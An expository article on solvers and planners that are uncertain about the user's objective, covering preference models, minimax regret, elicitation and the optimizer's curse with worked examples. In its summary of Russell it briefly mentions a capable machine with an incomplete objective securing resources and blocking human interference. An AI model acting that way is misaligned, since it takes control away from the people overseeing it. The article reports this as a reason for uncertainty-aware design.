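# Planners and constraint solvers that are uncertain about their objective

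## How solvers use an objective, and what changes when it is unknown

Solvers are programs that search a large set of possibilities, such as delivery routes, staff rosters or factory schedules, for one that meets certain requirements and scores as well as possible. The user normally supplies hard constraints, which define the feasible solutions, and an objective, which is a function that gives each feasible solution a number for the solver to maximize or minimize.

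The objective is meant to match what some person, the decision-maker, wants. The decision-maker's utility function gives the value of each solution to them. Most solvers treat the objective they are given as correct. A smaller body of work starts instead from a set of admissible objectives, meaning all those consistent with what the decision-maker has revealed so far. The solver then has to produce a good solution, or a good question for the decision-maker, when any objective in the set could be the true one.

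### The kinds of problem

Constraint satisfaction is the simplest kind of problem, because it has no objective. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with four yes-or-no variables, A, B, C and D. At least one of A and B must be true, at least one of B and C must be true, and A, B and D cannot all be true. Eight of the sixteen possible assignments satisfy all three constraints, and any of them is a correct answer.

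Constraint optimization adds a utility function, and the solver finds the feasible assignment with the highest value. Suppose A is worth 3 to the decision-maker, B 2, C 0 and D 4. The best assignment makes A, C and D true and B false, for a total of 7. If D is worth only 1, the feasible set is the same, but the best assignments make A and B true and D false, for a total of 5.

Scheduling problems have the same two parts. *The Job Shop Problem*, a tutorial for Google's solver OR-Tools, has three jobs made up of eight tasks. Each task needs a particular machine for a fixed time, the tasks of a job must run in order, and a machine can handle only one task at a time. The program defines these constraints first and then adds the objective, which is to minimize the time at which the last job ends. The shortest possible schedule takes 11 units of time. Every schedule of that length runs job 1 last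 on the busiest machine, so job 1 finishes at time 10 or later. A schedule of length 12 can finish it at time 8. If job 1 belongs to the most important customer, the longer schedule may well be better, but nothing in the constraints would indicate that.

More general software lets the user express such priorities, but the user still has to know them. In PyJobShop, an open-source scheduling library, the user defines the objective as a weighted sum of standard measures (Lan and Berkhout, 2025). The user can also give each job a deadline, which is a hard constraint, a due date by which it should ideally be ready, and a weight for its priority.

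A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions that each change the state in a predictable way, and a goal. The solution is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, if a robot is in the office, a parcel is in the depot, and the goal is to have the parcel in the office, the plan is to drive to the depot, pick up the parcel, drive back and put it down. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the general task as finding the least-cost action sequence that leads to a goal state. The objective therefore has two parts, the goal and the action costs, and either can leave something out. In the example, the robot's owner may also have wanted the robot back on its charger, which the goal doesn't include.

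A Markov decision process allows actions with uncertain outcomes. It has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy picks an action in each state, and the solution is a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. For example, over one day, running a worn machine earns a reward of 10 but breaks it with probability 0.2, while servicing it earns a certain 3. If a breakdown subtracts 30, the expected reward for running is 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so the policy should run the machine. If a breakdown subtracts 50, the expected reward for running is 0, so the policy should service it.

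### Where the objective enters the search

Real problems have far too many solutions to list, so a solver's speed depends on how many it can skip. Only some of this skipping requires an objective.

Constraint propagation does not use the objective. The solver narrows the values each variable can take by applying the consequences of one constraint to the others, and it searches when propagation alone does not settle the answer. In the four-variable example, setting B to false forces A and C to be true, and setting A and B to true forces D to be false. Neither step involves a utility, so both hold whatever the decision-maker wants.

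This depends on the constraints being accurate, though. Modellers often write preferences as hard constraints, as Boutilier and colleagues note in the constraint-satisfaction literature. If "no deliveries after six" is really a strong dislike but is written as a hard constraint, propagation removes late deliveries at the outset, and asking about the objective later will not bring them back.

Branch and bound, the main method of exact optimization, does need the objective. It splits the feasible solutions into branches, typically by fixing one variable at a time, and computes for each branch a bound that no solution inside can beat. If the bound is worse than the best solution found so far, the solver discards the branch. Suppose that, with the first set of values (3 for A, 2 for B, 4 for D), the solver has already found an assignment with B and D true and A false, worth 6. In the branch where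 A and B are both true, propagation has made D false, so no solution there is worth more than 5 and the solver discards the branch. If D is really worth 1, propagation was still right to make D false in that branch, but discarding the branch was a mistake, because the solution in hand is worth only 3 and the discarded branch contained the optimum.

A\*, the classic algorithm for finding cheapest paths, uses the objective to decide where to look next. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, rank each node n of a graph by

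f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The algorithm always expands the node with the smallest f. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road is shorter than that. As long as h never overestimates, A\* finds a cheapest path. The reason is that, until it finishes, some unexpanded node on a cheapest path has an f no larger than the optimal cost, so the algorithm picks that node before it accepts a more expensive arrival at the goal.

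Both terms of f are costs, and a cost depends on a judgement about what matters. If one road takes an hour and another charges a toll, someone has to decide how much money an hour is worth before g(n) can be a single number.

### What a solver can still discard

*Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search* (Benabbou and Perny, 2015) studies path search when the weights on the sub-objectives are unknown. Each step of a path has a cost for each sub-objective, such as time, distance or risk, and the decision-maker's overall cost is a weighted sum of these. If the weights were known, one could turn each list of costs into a single number and run ordinary A\*.

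A small graph in *Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation* (Benabbou and Perny, 2018) shows what happens otherwise. Six paths lead from start to goal, each with two costs. We can treat these as time and money. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on time, so the weight on money is 1 − w.

| Path (time, money) | Cheapest overall when | With w unknown |
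|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | w is below 1/3 | keep |
| (5, 4) | w is between 1/3 and 1/2 | keep |
| (1, 8) | w is above 1/2 | keep |
| (4, 7) | never | discard |
| (6, 6) | never | discard |
| (6, 8) | never | discard |

The last two paths are easy to rule out, since (5, 4) is better than both in time and in money. The path (4, 7) is faster than (5, 4) and cheaper than (1, 8), so neither of those is better than it in both time and money. But (5, 4) has a lower overall cost than (4, 7) whenever w is below 3/4, and (1, 8) has a lower overall cost than (4, 7) whenever w is above 1/4. These ranges cover every possible weight, so (4, 7) can never be the best choice.

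So a solver can safely discard a branch only if, under every admissible objective, some solution elsewhere is better than anything in the branch. That solution can differ between objectives.

This rule prunes less than the ordinary one. If w were known to be 0.6, the solver would keep only the path (1, 8), with a cost of 3.8, and discard the other five. With w unknown, it has to keep three of the six. The rule also prunes less before any path is complete. Ordinary A\* needs to keep only one lowest-cost route to each junction, but here the solver has to keep two of the three partial routes that reach one of the junctions.

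Keeping more paths can take much longer. On random graphs with 200 nodes, Benabbou and Perny timed a procedure that first computes every path that no other path matches or beats on all criteria, then questions a simulated decision-maker. It took about a second on average with two criteria, 1.3 minutes with three, and more than two hours with four. This procedure does not use the safe rule and would have kept (4, 7). They also timed two versions that use the safe rule with a small tolerance and ask questions during the search. With two criteria, both were slower than the first procedure, at half a minute and 2.9 minutes. With four, both were faster, at 1.5 and 78 minutes. With five, the slower of the two took ten hours, compared with about three for the first procedure.

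Branch and bound has the same problem. Benabbou and Perny also work through an assignment problem with four agents, four items and two criteria, which has 24 feasible solutions. The search starts from two of these, each the best on one criterion. It cannot discard either of the first two branches, because each contains a solution that, under some weights, is more than 4 units better than both starting solutions. Each answer from the decision-maker rules out some weights, and after the third answer the algorithm can discard all the remaining branches. It does not have to restart after an answer, because a branch that loses under every weight in a set also loses under every weight in any subset.

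When the objective is unknown, "the optimum" is no longer defined, and two weaker notions replace it. A solution is possibly optimal if it is best under at least one admissible objective, and necessarily optimal if it is best under all of them. The graph above has three possibly optimal paths and no necessarily optimal one. *Computing Possibly Optimal Solutions for Multi-Objective Constraint Optimisation with Tradeoffs*, by Wilson, Razak and Marinescu, presents a branch-and-bound algorithm that computes the whole set of possibly optimal solutions.

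To choose one of the three routes, the solver needs either a rule for choosing under uncertainty (for instance, taking the solution with the smallest worst-case regret) or more information. Boutilier and colleagues argue that in many, if not most, cases a very partial description of the utility function is enough to find an optimal or nearly optimal decision. Preferences among infeasible outcomes do not directly matter, and neither do exact preferences among solutions that have already been ruled out. In the six-path graph, one answer settles the choice. If the decision-maker prefers (1, 8) to (5, 4), then w is at least 1/2, and the choice is the same whether w is 0.6 or 0.9.

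### Uncertainty about the world is a different problem

Planners and schedulers have long dealt with uncertain facts about the world, such as how long a task will take, how much demand there will be and whether an action will fail. In the example of the worn machine, the breakdown probability of 0.2 is such a fact, and maintenance records can improve the estimate. How much the owner minds a missed delivery is part of the objective, and the evidence for it has to come from the owner. An error about such facts can also make a schedule infeasible, as when a task runs longer than expected, whereas a new objective only reorders the feasible schedules.

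Russell accepts averaging over the possible objectives when the uncertainty can never be resolved, but points out that it fails when more evidence about the true objective can arrive. Suppose a breakdown costs a machine's owner either 30 or 50, with equal probability. At the average of 40, running the machine is worth 2 and servicing it is worth 3, so servicing is the better choice. If the owner can first say which figure is right, the solver can run the machine when the answer is 30, which is worth 4, and service it when the answer is 50, which is worth 3. Asking raises the expected value to 3.5, but a solver that uses only the average would have no reason to ask.

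### Russell's case against the fixed objective

Russell calls the usual arrangement, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the "standard model". He finds it in control theory, statistics, economics and AI, and considers it a mistake despite its successes. He argues that it is reasonable to equate human intelligence with achieving one's own objectives, but that machines should achieve our objectives, which are in us rather than in the machines. People can write down the whole objective for a game of Go, but they have very little chance of doing so outside such artificial settings. A capable machine with an incomplete objective may secure resources and block interference in order to achieve it. Russell's shorter essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the more everyday example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks and, he says,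 learn to make users more predictable.

Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences, which starts out uncertain about them and learns about them from human behaviour. A fixed objective remains as a special case for the rare occasions when people can state everything that matters. Russell also argues that this uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer to people. He calls for rebuilding search, constraint satisfaction, planning and other fields without the assumption of a known objective. In each field, he writes, the key questions are how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how information about preferences should reach it while it runs. He calls uncertainty about objectives "surprisingly understudied". That seems fair for AI as a whole but a little less so for solvers, since Boutilier and colleagues were working on both questions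 sixteen years earlier, though they too complained that their field paid the subject scant attention. Russell's argument about machines seizing control hardly applies to a job-shop scheduler, which has no means of doing so. His objection to assuming a known objective does apply, because users often guess at the weights they enter and the solver optimizes whatever weights it is given.

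## Describing the uncertainty and choosing a decision rule

A solver cannot search over every preference a person might have, so someone first has to choose a form for the objective and mark which parts of it are unknown. The form determines which preferences the solver can represent and how much harder the search becomes. The solver also needs a rule for choosing one solution when the admissible objectives rank the solutions differently.

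### Four ways to write down an unknown objective

The commonest form is a weighted sum. If a solution x has sub-objectives φ₁(x) to φₙ(x), its utility is

u(x; w) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x),

and the weights w are the unknown part. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a route planner who cares about duration, fuel consumption and driver familiarity. Stating the weights outright is hard, but comparing two routes is easier. An ordinary solver can use the sum as its objective as soon as it has estimates of the weights. The estimates also carry over from one problem to the next, because a dispatcher is likely to balance distance against fuel in the same way for tomorrow's stops as for today's.

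The sub-objectives can also be logical conditions. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes a traveller who gives one weight to a total journey time of at most five hours and another to having fewer than two stopovers. A Max-SMT solver, which handles conditions that mix yes-or-no variables with arithmetic, then finds the flight whose satisfied conditions have the largest total weight.

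A plain weighted sum cannot express interactions between sub-objectives. Campigotto and colleagues give the example of a house buyer who wants a garden only if there is no park nearby. A weight on the garden adds the same amount whether or not there is a park, so no choice of weights fits this buyer. The modeller can add "garden or park" as a further sub-objective, but only after realizing that the two interact.

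Generalized additive independence, or GAI, allows for interactions from the start. The utility is a sum of local functions, called factors, each covering a small group of attributes:

u(x) = f₁(x[1]) + … + f_K(x[K]),

where x[k] is the part of the solution that factor k covers. Groups can overlap. If every group has one attribute, this is an additive utility again, and if a single group contains all of them, it can represent any utility function, at the price of one number for every possible solution. In between, the savings can be large. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, study decisions about prenatal testing, with more than 70 realistic outcomes. A suitable sum of smaller functions needs 27 numbers.

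Solvers can handle this form well. Boutilier and colleagues encode it as an integer program with one 0–1 variable for each combination of values in each factor, so the program grows with the number of entries in the factors, and not with the number of solutions. When the entries are unknown, they replace each one with an interval. In the four-variable problem from the previous section, their intervals are:

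| Factor | Both true | Only the first true | Only the second true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(A, B) | 9 to 17 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 11 | 0 to 3 |
| f₂(B, C) | 2 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 5 |

Such intervals are hard to get from a person because different factor values can give the same totals. If we add 10 to every entry of f₁ in which B is true and subtract 10 from every entry of f₂ in which B is true, no solution's total changes, but the entries of f₁ may now be in a different order. A question about how much someone likes "A and B together" therefore has no definite answer until the other factor has a fixed scale. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities*, point out that earlier work on regret ignored this problem. They hold the neighbouring attributes at reference values while asking about one factor, then ask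 about two complete solutions per factor to put the factors on a common scale. Most of the elicitation uses the local questions, which helps because people have difficulty comparing options on more than five or six attributes.

Soft constraints also score combinations of values, but often combine the scores differently. *Elicitation strategies for fuzzy constraint problems with missing preferences* (Gelain, Pini and colleagues, 2009) studies fuzzy constraints, in which each combination has a preference between 0 and 1 and a solution is only as good as its lowest preference. This suits cautious applications (the paper's examples are medicine and space), but a high preference can't make up for a low one, so a solution with preferences 0.4 and 0.4 beats one with 0.3 and 1.

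If some preferences are missing, the solver runs branch and bound twice, once with all of them set to 0 and once with all of them set to 1. If the best value is the same in both runs, any optimum of the first run is necessarily optimal. For example, suppose solution S has preferences 0.4 and "unknown", and solution T has 0.5 and 0.9. T is worth 0.5 and S can never be worth more than 0.4, so the missing preference does not matter. If the 0.4 were 0.6, the two runs would give 0.5 and 0.6, and the solver would have to ask for the missing preference.

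Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, represent preferences without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Each preference holds "all else being equal". The network records which choices affect the preferences for others, and each choice has a small table of preferences. In this example, the network gives a complete ranking, from best to worst: fish and white, fish and red, vegetable and red, vegetable and white. Fish and red ranks above vegetable and red because the diner prefers fish soup whatever the wine. The ranking therefore implies that the wrong soup is worse than the wrong wine, although the diner never stated this.

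To find the best outcome in a network without cycles, a program sets each variable to its preferred value, starting with the ones that depend on nothing. This method takes time proportional to the number of variables and still works if some values are fixed in advance. General constraints are harder to handle. If a nurse prefers mornings to evenings and weekdays to weekends, and no weekday morning is free, the network doesn't determine whether a weekday evening is better than a weekend morning. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that even determining whether a network ranks one outcome above another is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

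Learning a full network can also take many questions. The bounds in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) imply that identifying an arbitrary acyclic network over ten yes-or-no attributes takes at least about 425 questions in the worst case.

A complete ranking would be enough to choose the best solution. Boutilier and colleagues prefer numerical utilities because a solver with incomplete information may have to return a solution that isn't the best, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse it is. The decision rules below all need numbers for this reason.

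### A set of objectives or a probability distribution

A solver can represent its uncertainty about the weights in two main ways. The first is a set W of admissible weights. If the decision-maker prefers x to y, the solver adds the constraint u(x; w) ≥ u(y; w), which is linear in w, and keeps only the part of W that satisfies it. The second is a probability distribution over the weights, which the solver updates after each answer.

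A distribution over the weights contains more information than a set of possible weights, but it needs a basis. Chajewska and colleagues point out that medical centres collect databases of patients' utilities, which can be used to estimate how preferences vary in the population, and that this estimate can serve as a starting point for a new patient. They contrast this with using one "universal" utility function for everybody, which had led to prenatal testing being recommended for all women over 35. Few schedulers have a comparable database. Bounds on the weights are easier to obtain and maintain, as Boutilier and colleagues argue, and the computation is simpler. However, a set treats barely plausible weights the same as very likely ones, and a single mistaken answer can exclude the true weights.

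### The decision rules

A manager has three feasible rosters, each scored on savings and on how well it meets staff wishes. A scores (12, 1), B scores (9, 3) and C scores (5, 5). Let w be the weight on savings, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on wishes. The utilities are 1 + 11w for A, 3 + 6w for B, and 5 for C.

With a probability distribution, the solver can maximize expected utility, E[u(x; w)]. With only a set W, it can use maximin, which picks the solution with the largest value of

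min over w in W of u(x; w).

Minimax regret takes three steps. The pairwise regret of choosing x when x′ was available is the most that x′ could turn out to be better:

R(x, x′, W) = max over w in W of [u(x′; w) − u(x; w)].

The max regret of x is its pairwise regret against the worst rival,

MR(x, W) = max over feasible x′ of R(x, x′, W),

and the minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any feasible solution attains,

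MMR(W) = min over feasible x of MR(x, W).

| Roster | Expected utility, w uniform on [0, 1] | Minimum utility | Max regret | Best roster when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 1) | **6.5** | 1 | 4 | w is above 0.4 |
| B (9, 3) | 6 | 3 | **3** | w is between 1/3 and 0.4 |
| C (5, 5) | 5 | **5** | 7 | w is below 1/3 |

Each rule picks a different roster. Expected utility favours A, which is best over 60% of the range of w. Maximin picks C, whose utility is 5 whatever the weight. Minimax regret picks B. Each roster's regret is largest at one end of the range, because the best available utility is a convex function of w and the roster's own utility is linear. At w = 1, where only savings count, A is best, and the regret is 3 for B and 7 for C. At w = 0, where only wishes count, C is best, and the regret is 2 for B and 4 for A. B's largest regret is therefore 3, against A at w = 1, compared with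 4 for A and 7 for C.

Maximin and minimax regret are easy to confuse because both are based on the worst case. Maximin uses the weight that gives a roster its lowest score, even if every other roster scores just as badly at that weight. Regret includes only losses that a different roster would have avoided. Regret seems the better guide to someone's preferences, since a low score that no feasible roster could improve is no reason to avoid a particular one.

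Disagreement between the rules disappears if one solution is necessarily optimal, that is, if

u(x; w) ≥ u(x′; w) for every feasible x′ and every w in W.

*Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) notes that a solution's max regret is zero exactly when it is optimal for every w in W. Such a solution also has the highest expected utility under any distribution on W and the highest minimum utility over W. If the manager can say that w is at least 0.4, A meets this condition and there is nothing left to decide.

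The same formulas work with intervals in a GAI model. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, the hard constraints allow five combinations of A, B and C, and minimax regret picks the one with A and B true and C false. This combination is worth at least 9 + 0 = 9. The rival with A and C true and B false shares no factor entry with it and could be worth as much as 8 + 8 = 16, so its max regret is 7. The other four combinations have max regrets of 10, 15, 15 and 18. If two solutions share a factor entry, that entry cancels out, however wide its interval. Five combinations can be compared by hand, but real problems need special algorithms because both the solution and its rival range over an enormous feasible set.

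### The case against minimax regret

The roster example illustrates a standard objection to minimax regret. When A, B and C are all available, the rule picks B. If C is removed, the max regrets of A and B are 2 and 3, so the rule picks A. The choice between A and B thus depends on whether C is available, even though the rule never picks C. This violates the principle known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. A defender of the rule can reply that C is not entirely irrelevant, because its presence doubles the manager's regret from choosing A if only staff wishes matter. But that reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks a preference between A and B should depend only on A and B.

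Another objection is that the rule is too cautious. B is the best roster for only one fifteenth of the possible weights, and the rule chooses it because of the two extreme weights, however unlikely they are. A Bayesian would add that the decision-maker might as well put probabilities on the weights and maximize expected utility.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms but reply that they use regret for a different purpose. The usual debate is about how people should choose, or do choose, when the state of the world is uncertain. In their setting, a program acting for someone else is uncertain about that person's utility function, and it often has no reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide range of users. They accept Bayesian methods where good probabilities exist, but note that utility functions are so complex that representing a prior over them usually requires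 approximations.

They also value the guarantee that the expected loss from choosing x cannot exceed MR(x, W), whatever the true distribution on W. A recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "of cold comfort" to a user for whom it is far from optimal. In procurement, they report, clients object to missing possible savings even when the odds of doing so are low. Finally, they argue that the pessimism matters little in practice, because a few well-chosen questions usually reduce max regret to a very low level.

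The guarantee is valid but can be loose. With w uniform, A's expected loss compared with always having the best roster is 0.73, and B's is 1.23. The corresponding guarantees are 4 and 3, so B has the better guarantee but the larger expected loss. The point about questions is persuasive if the solver can ask some. If it has to act at once, minimax regret is hard to justify unless the decision-maker wants a bound on the worst case or nobody has any idea which weights are likely. The defence also doesn't address minimax regret's dependence on irrelevant alternatives, though that matters less if the feasible set stays the same throughout.

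### When uncertainty about the weights makes no difference

Expected utility has a peculiarity of its own. When utility is linear in the weights, the average passes straight through the sum:

E[u(x; w)] = E[w₁]φ₁(x) + … + E[wₙ]φₙ(x) = u(x; E[w]).

So the expected utility of every solution equals its utility at the mean weights. The solver can replace the distribution with its mean, run as usual, and get the exact answer. Chajewska and colleagues call the corresponding result for patients' utilities "easy (and well-known)". In their setting, the decision problem can be solved by treating the mean utility of each outcome as its true utility.

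For the rosters, the mean of w is 0.5, and roster A has the highest average utility, 6.5. This is true whether w is certain to be 0.5 or equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risk-neutral solver, meaning one that maximizes only average utility, therefore chooses as if w were certain to equal its mean when it has to act once and learns nothing first. Adding a distribution over the weights to such a solver changes nothing unless it changes the mean.

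The result depends on utility being linear in the unknown quantities. It covers GAI models, whose factor entries add up, but it fails for an unknown threshold. Suppose a customer's penalty is 1 for each hour of delay beyond some limit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 4 hours. A job that is 2 hours late has a penalty of 2 or 0, so 1 on average, but the penalty calculated from the mean limit of 2 hours is 0. Averaging the customer's utility for each job, rather than the limit, still gives the right answer.

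Uncertainty does affect the choice if the solver can do something other than commit to a roster. If it can ask for w first, as in the example of the worn machine, its expected utility rises from 6.5 to 7.23. It could also defer the choice to the manager. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule from Madras and colleagues, under which a system defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of consulting the expert. If the manager would always recognize the best roster, handing over all three is worthwhile as long as doing so reduces utility by less than 0.73. The same paper adds that, in a sequence of actions, deferring is most beneficial before the system does anything irreversible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that deferring is optimal for a machine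 that is uncertain about a person's utility if the person chooses rationally. Deferring is less attractive if the manager is tired and misreads the rosters.

Hedging means choosing an option that will still be useful once the true weights are known. Suppose the manager can publish a provisional roster and replace it once w is known, with a utility penalty of 0.5. This option's expected utility is 7.23 − 0.5 = 6.73, better than A. A solver that plugs in w = 0.5 would value it at 6.5 − 0.5 = 6 and reject it, because it treats w as already known, so there is nothing to learn. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, a 2022 paper on this kind of problem, the best policy before the true reward is known balances the average reward over the possible reward functions against, roughly, how well the agent could still do on average once it knows which of them is true. The balance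 depends on the probability of finding out at each step.

### Bad scales and missing features

All three rules depend on the units of the sub-objectives. If the savings of 12, 9 and 5 are in thousands of dollars, re-entering them in tens of thousands changes the scores to (1.2, 1), (0.9, 3) and (0.5, 5). With w still between 0 and 1, expected utility with a uniform w and minimax regret now both pick C, while maximin picks A. All three choices have changed, although the rosters and the manager are the same as before.

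This happens because a weight is an exchange rate. At w = 0.5, one point of wishes used to be worth a thousand dollars, and now it is worth ten thousand. The full range from 0 to 1 still covers every possible rate, so all three rosters remain possibly optimal, but each rate now goes with a different share of the range and a different amount of utility. To fix this, the modeller has to choose ranges for the weights in terms the decision-maker recognizes, such as how much money one more satisfied request is worth.

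The overall scale of each utility function matters too. Boutilier (2003) shows that decisions based on averaging over utility functions depend on how each function is represented. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's preferences, but it makes them count ten times as much in an average. Suppose w is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A has the highest average on the original scores. If we first rescale each of the two utility functions so that its best roster scores 1 and its worst scores 0, B wins with an average of 0.54, against 0.5 for both A and C. Which version is correct depends on how someone decides to compare a gain under one possible set of preferences with a gain under the other.

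The damage that wrong weights can do is limited. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers objectives that contain all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates, for instance a + 2b when people's true value is 2a + b. Optimizing such an objective can lead to a very bad outcome only if one exists on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes for which no alternative is at least as good on every attribute and better on some. A solver with the wrong positive weights still won't choose a roster that is worse than another on both savings and wishes.

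A missing feature removes this protection. Suppose there are two versions of roster B, both scoring (9, 3), and one of them gives a nurse ten night shifts in a row. Every weighted sum of savings and wishes rates them equally, so no answer about w can separate them. Max regret doesn't help either, because it covers only objectives the model can express. If w is close to 1, a roster may be necessarily optimal under the model, with a max regret of zero, even though the manager would immediately reject it. A missing hard constraint causes a similar problem.

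Optimizing the listed features tends to take resources from the unlisted ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses a machine that can move limited resources between attributes, and finds conditions under which optimizing an objective that omits some of them lowers true utility without limit. With a finite set of rosters the loss is bounded, because one of them is the worst, but the same mechanism applies. Rest periods cost money, so a solver whose objective omits them will cut them when that lowers the total cost. One mitigation in the paper is to keep the omitted attributes as they are. For a scheduler, this might mean staying close to last month's roster in every respect nobody has asked to change.

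A solver can sometimes learn the missing feature. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani discuss car buyers who care about safety but mean different things by it. For a parent it may mean child restraints and airbags, and for a keen driver, the braking system. They write the utility as

u(x; w, c) = r(x; w) + w_b c(x),

where r covers the catalogue features, c(x) is 1 if car x meets the buyer's own definition of safe and 0 otherwise, and w_b is the value of meeting it. The definition c is as unknown as the weights, so max regret now also ranges over all the definitions that fit the buyer's answers so far. *Coactive Critiquing* instead adds new features when users' criticisms of proposed solutions call for them. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani's method works only for features definable in terms of attributes already in the catalogue. If no field in the roster data records how long a nurse travels home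 at night, no question about weights or definitions will lead the solver to take it into account.

### The optimizer's curse

Even with the right features and scales, the solver usually works with estimates, and the option with the highest estimate should be expected to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

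The winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which option wins. This is because the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That estimate equals, on average, the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's.

The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because errors then change which option ranks first less often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when neighboring true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. Their original paper had 0.22 and 0.00, which understated the problem.

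Solvers are especially prone to this bias because they take the maximum over a huge number of solutions, many of which may be nearly tied. The errors in the solutions' estimated values aren't independent, since one wrong weight can affect all of them, but the bias remains. Suppose the true w for the rosters is 0.4, so that A and B are each worth 5.4 and C is worth 5. An unbiased procedure estimates w as 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. At 0.2 the solver picks C and reports a value of 5, which is correct. At 0.6 it picks A and reports 7.6, which is 2.2 too high. On average, it reports a value of 6.3, but the roster it picks is worth 5.2.

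Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. For unknown weights, this means using their mean after updating the prior with the decision-maker's answers. By the mean-weights result, the solver then reports the expected value, under the updated distribution, of the solution it picks. If the prior is sound, the solution's value does not fall short of the reported value on average. If the prior is poor, some of the bias can return.

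If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the adjustment lowers the reported value of the top option without changing which option ranks first. With unequal noise, it can change the choice. For example, suppose two schedules come from a population whose true values have mean 5 and variance 4. The first has an estimate of 9 with error variance 12, and the second has an estimate of 8 with error variance 4. The adjustment keeps a quarter of the amount by which the first estimate exceeds the mean and half of that amount for the second, giving 6 and 6.5, so the solver should choose the second schedule.

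## Computing the solution with the smallest worst-case regret

One of the test problems below has about 62 billion configurations, and so roughly 4 × 10²¹ ordered pairs of a solution and a rival. Boutilier and colleagues avoid nearly all of these comparisons by splitting regret into small local terms and considering rival solutions one at a time.

### Regret as a sum of local terms

Their small example has two factors, f₁(A, B) and f₂(B, C), with an interval for each entry. An entry can lie anywhere in its interval, whatever the others are. So the worst case for choosing x instead of x′ puts every entry that x uses at its lower bound and every entry that x′ uses at its upper bound. Entries that both solutions use cancel out, as before. This gives

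R(x, x′, W) = r₁ + … + r_K,

where r_k is zero if x and x′ use the same entry of factor k, and otherwise the upper bound of the entry x′ uses minus the lower bound of the entry x uses.

Five combinations of A, B and C are feasible. In the table, "AB" means that A and B are true and C is false. Each row gives the regret of choosing one combination instead of each alternative.

| Choice | vs ABC | vs AB | vs AC | vs BC | vs B | Max regret |
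|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| **AB** | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 | **7** |
| AC | 12 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| BC | 7 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Take the 8 in the first row. ABC and AB both have A and B true, so their f₁ entry cancels. In f₂, having B with C is worth at least 2 and having B without C is worth at most 10, so the regret is 10 − 2 = 8. (Boutilier and colleagues print a max regret of 15 for B, but their intervals give 11. A few other entries in their last two rows are also wrong. AB has the smallest max regret either way.)

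The local terms are constants that the solver can compute in advance. Finding the worst rival for a given x is then an ordinary optimization problem whose size grows with the number of factor entries rather than the number of solutions.

### Adding one rival at a time

The whole problem is to choose x and a number M so that M is as small as possible and M ≥ R(x, x′, W) for every feasible rival x′. There is one constraint per rival, which is far too many to write down, but most of them never affect the answer. The method, called constraint generation, looks for the few that do:

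1. Start a list with any one feasible rival.
2. Find the solution x whose largest regret against the rivals on the list is smallest. Call this regret m. The true minimax regret is at least m, because adding rivals can only increase regret.
3. Find the witness for x, the feasible rival against which x has its largest regret, r. The true minimax regret is at most r, because the solver could stop and return x.
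4. If r equals m, x is optimal. Otherwise, add the witness to the list and go back to step 2.

On the small example, starting with ABC as the only rival, the method takes three rounds.

| Round | Rivals on the list | Choice | Lower bound m | Witness | Upper bound r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | ABC | 0 | B | 10 |
| 2 | ABC, B | AB | 4 | AC | 7 |
| 3 | ABC, B, AC | AB | 7 | AC | 7 |

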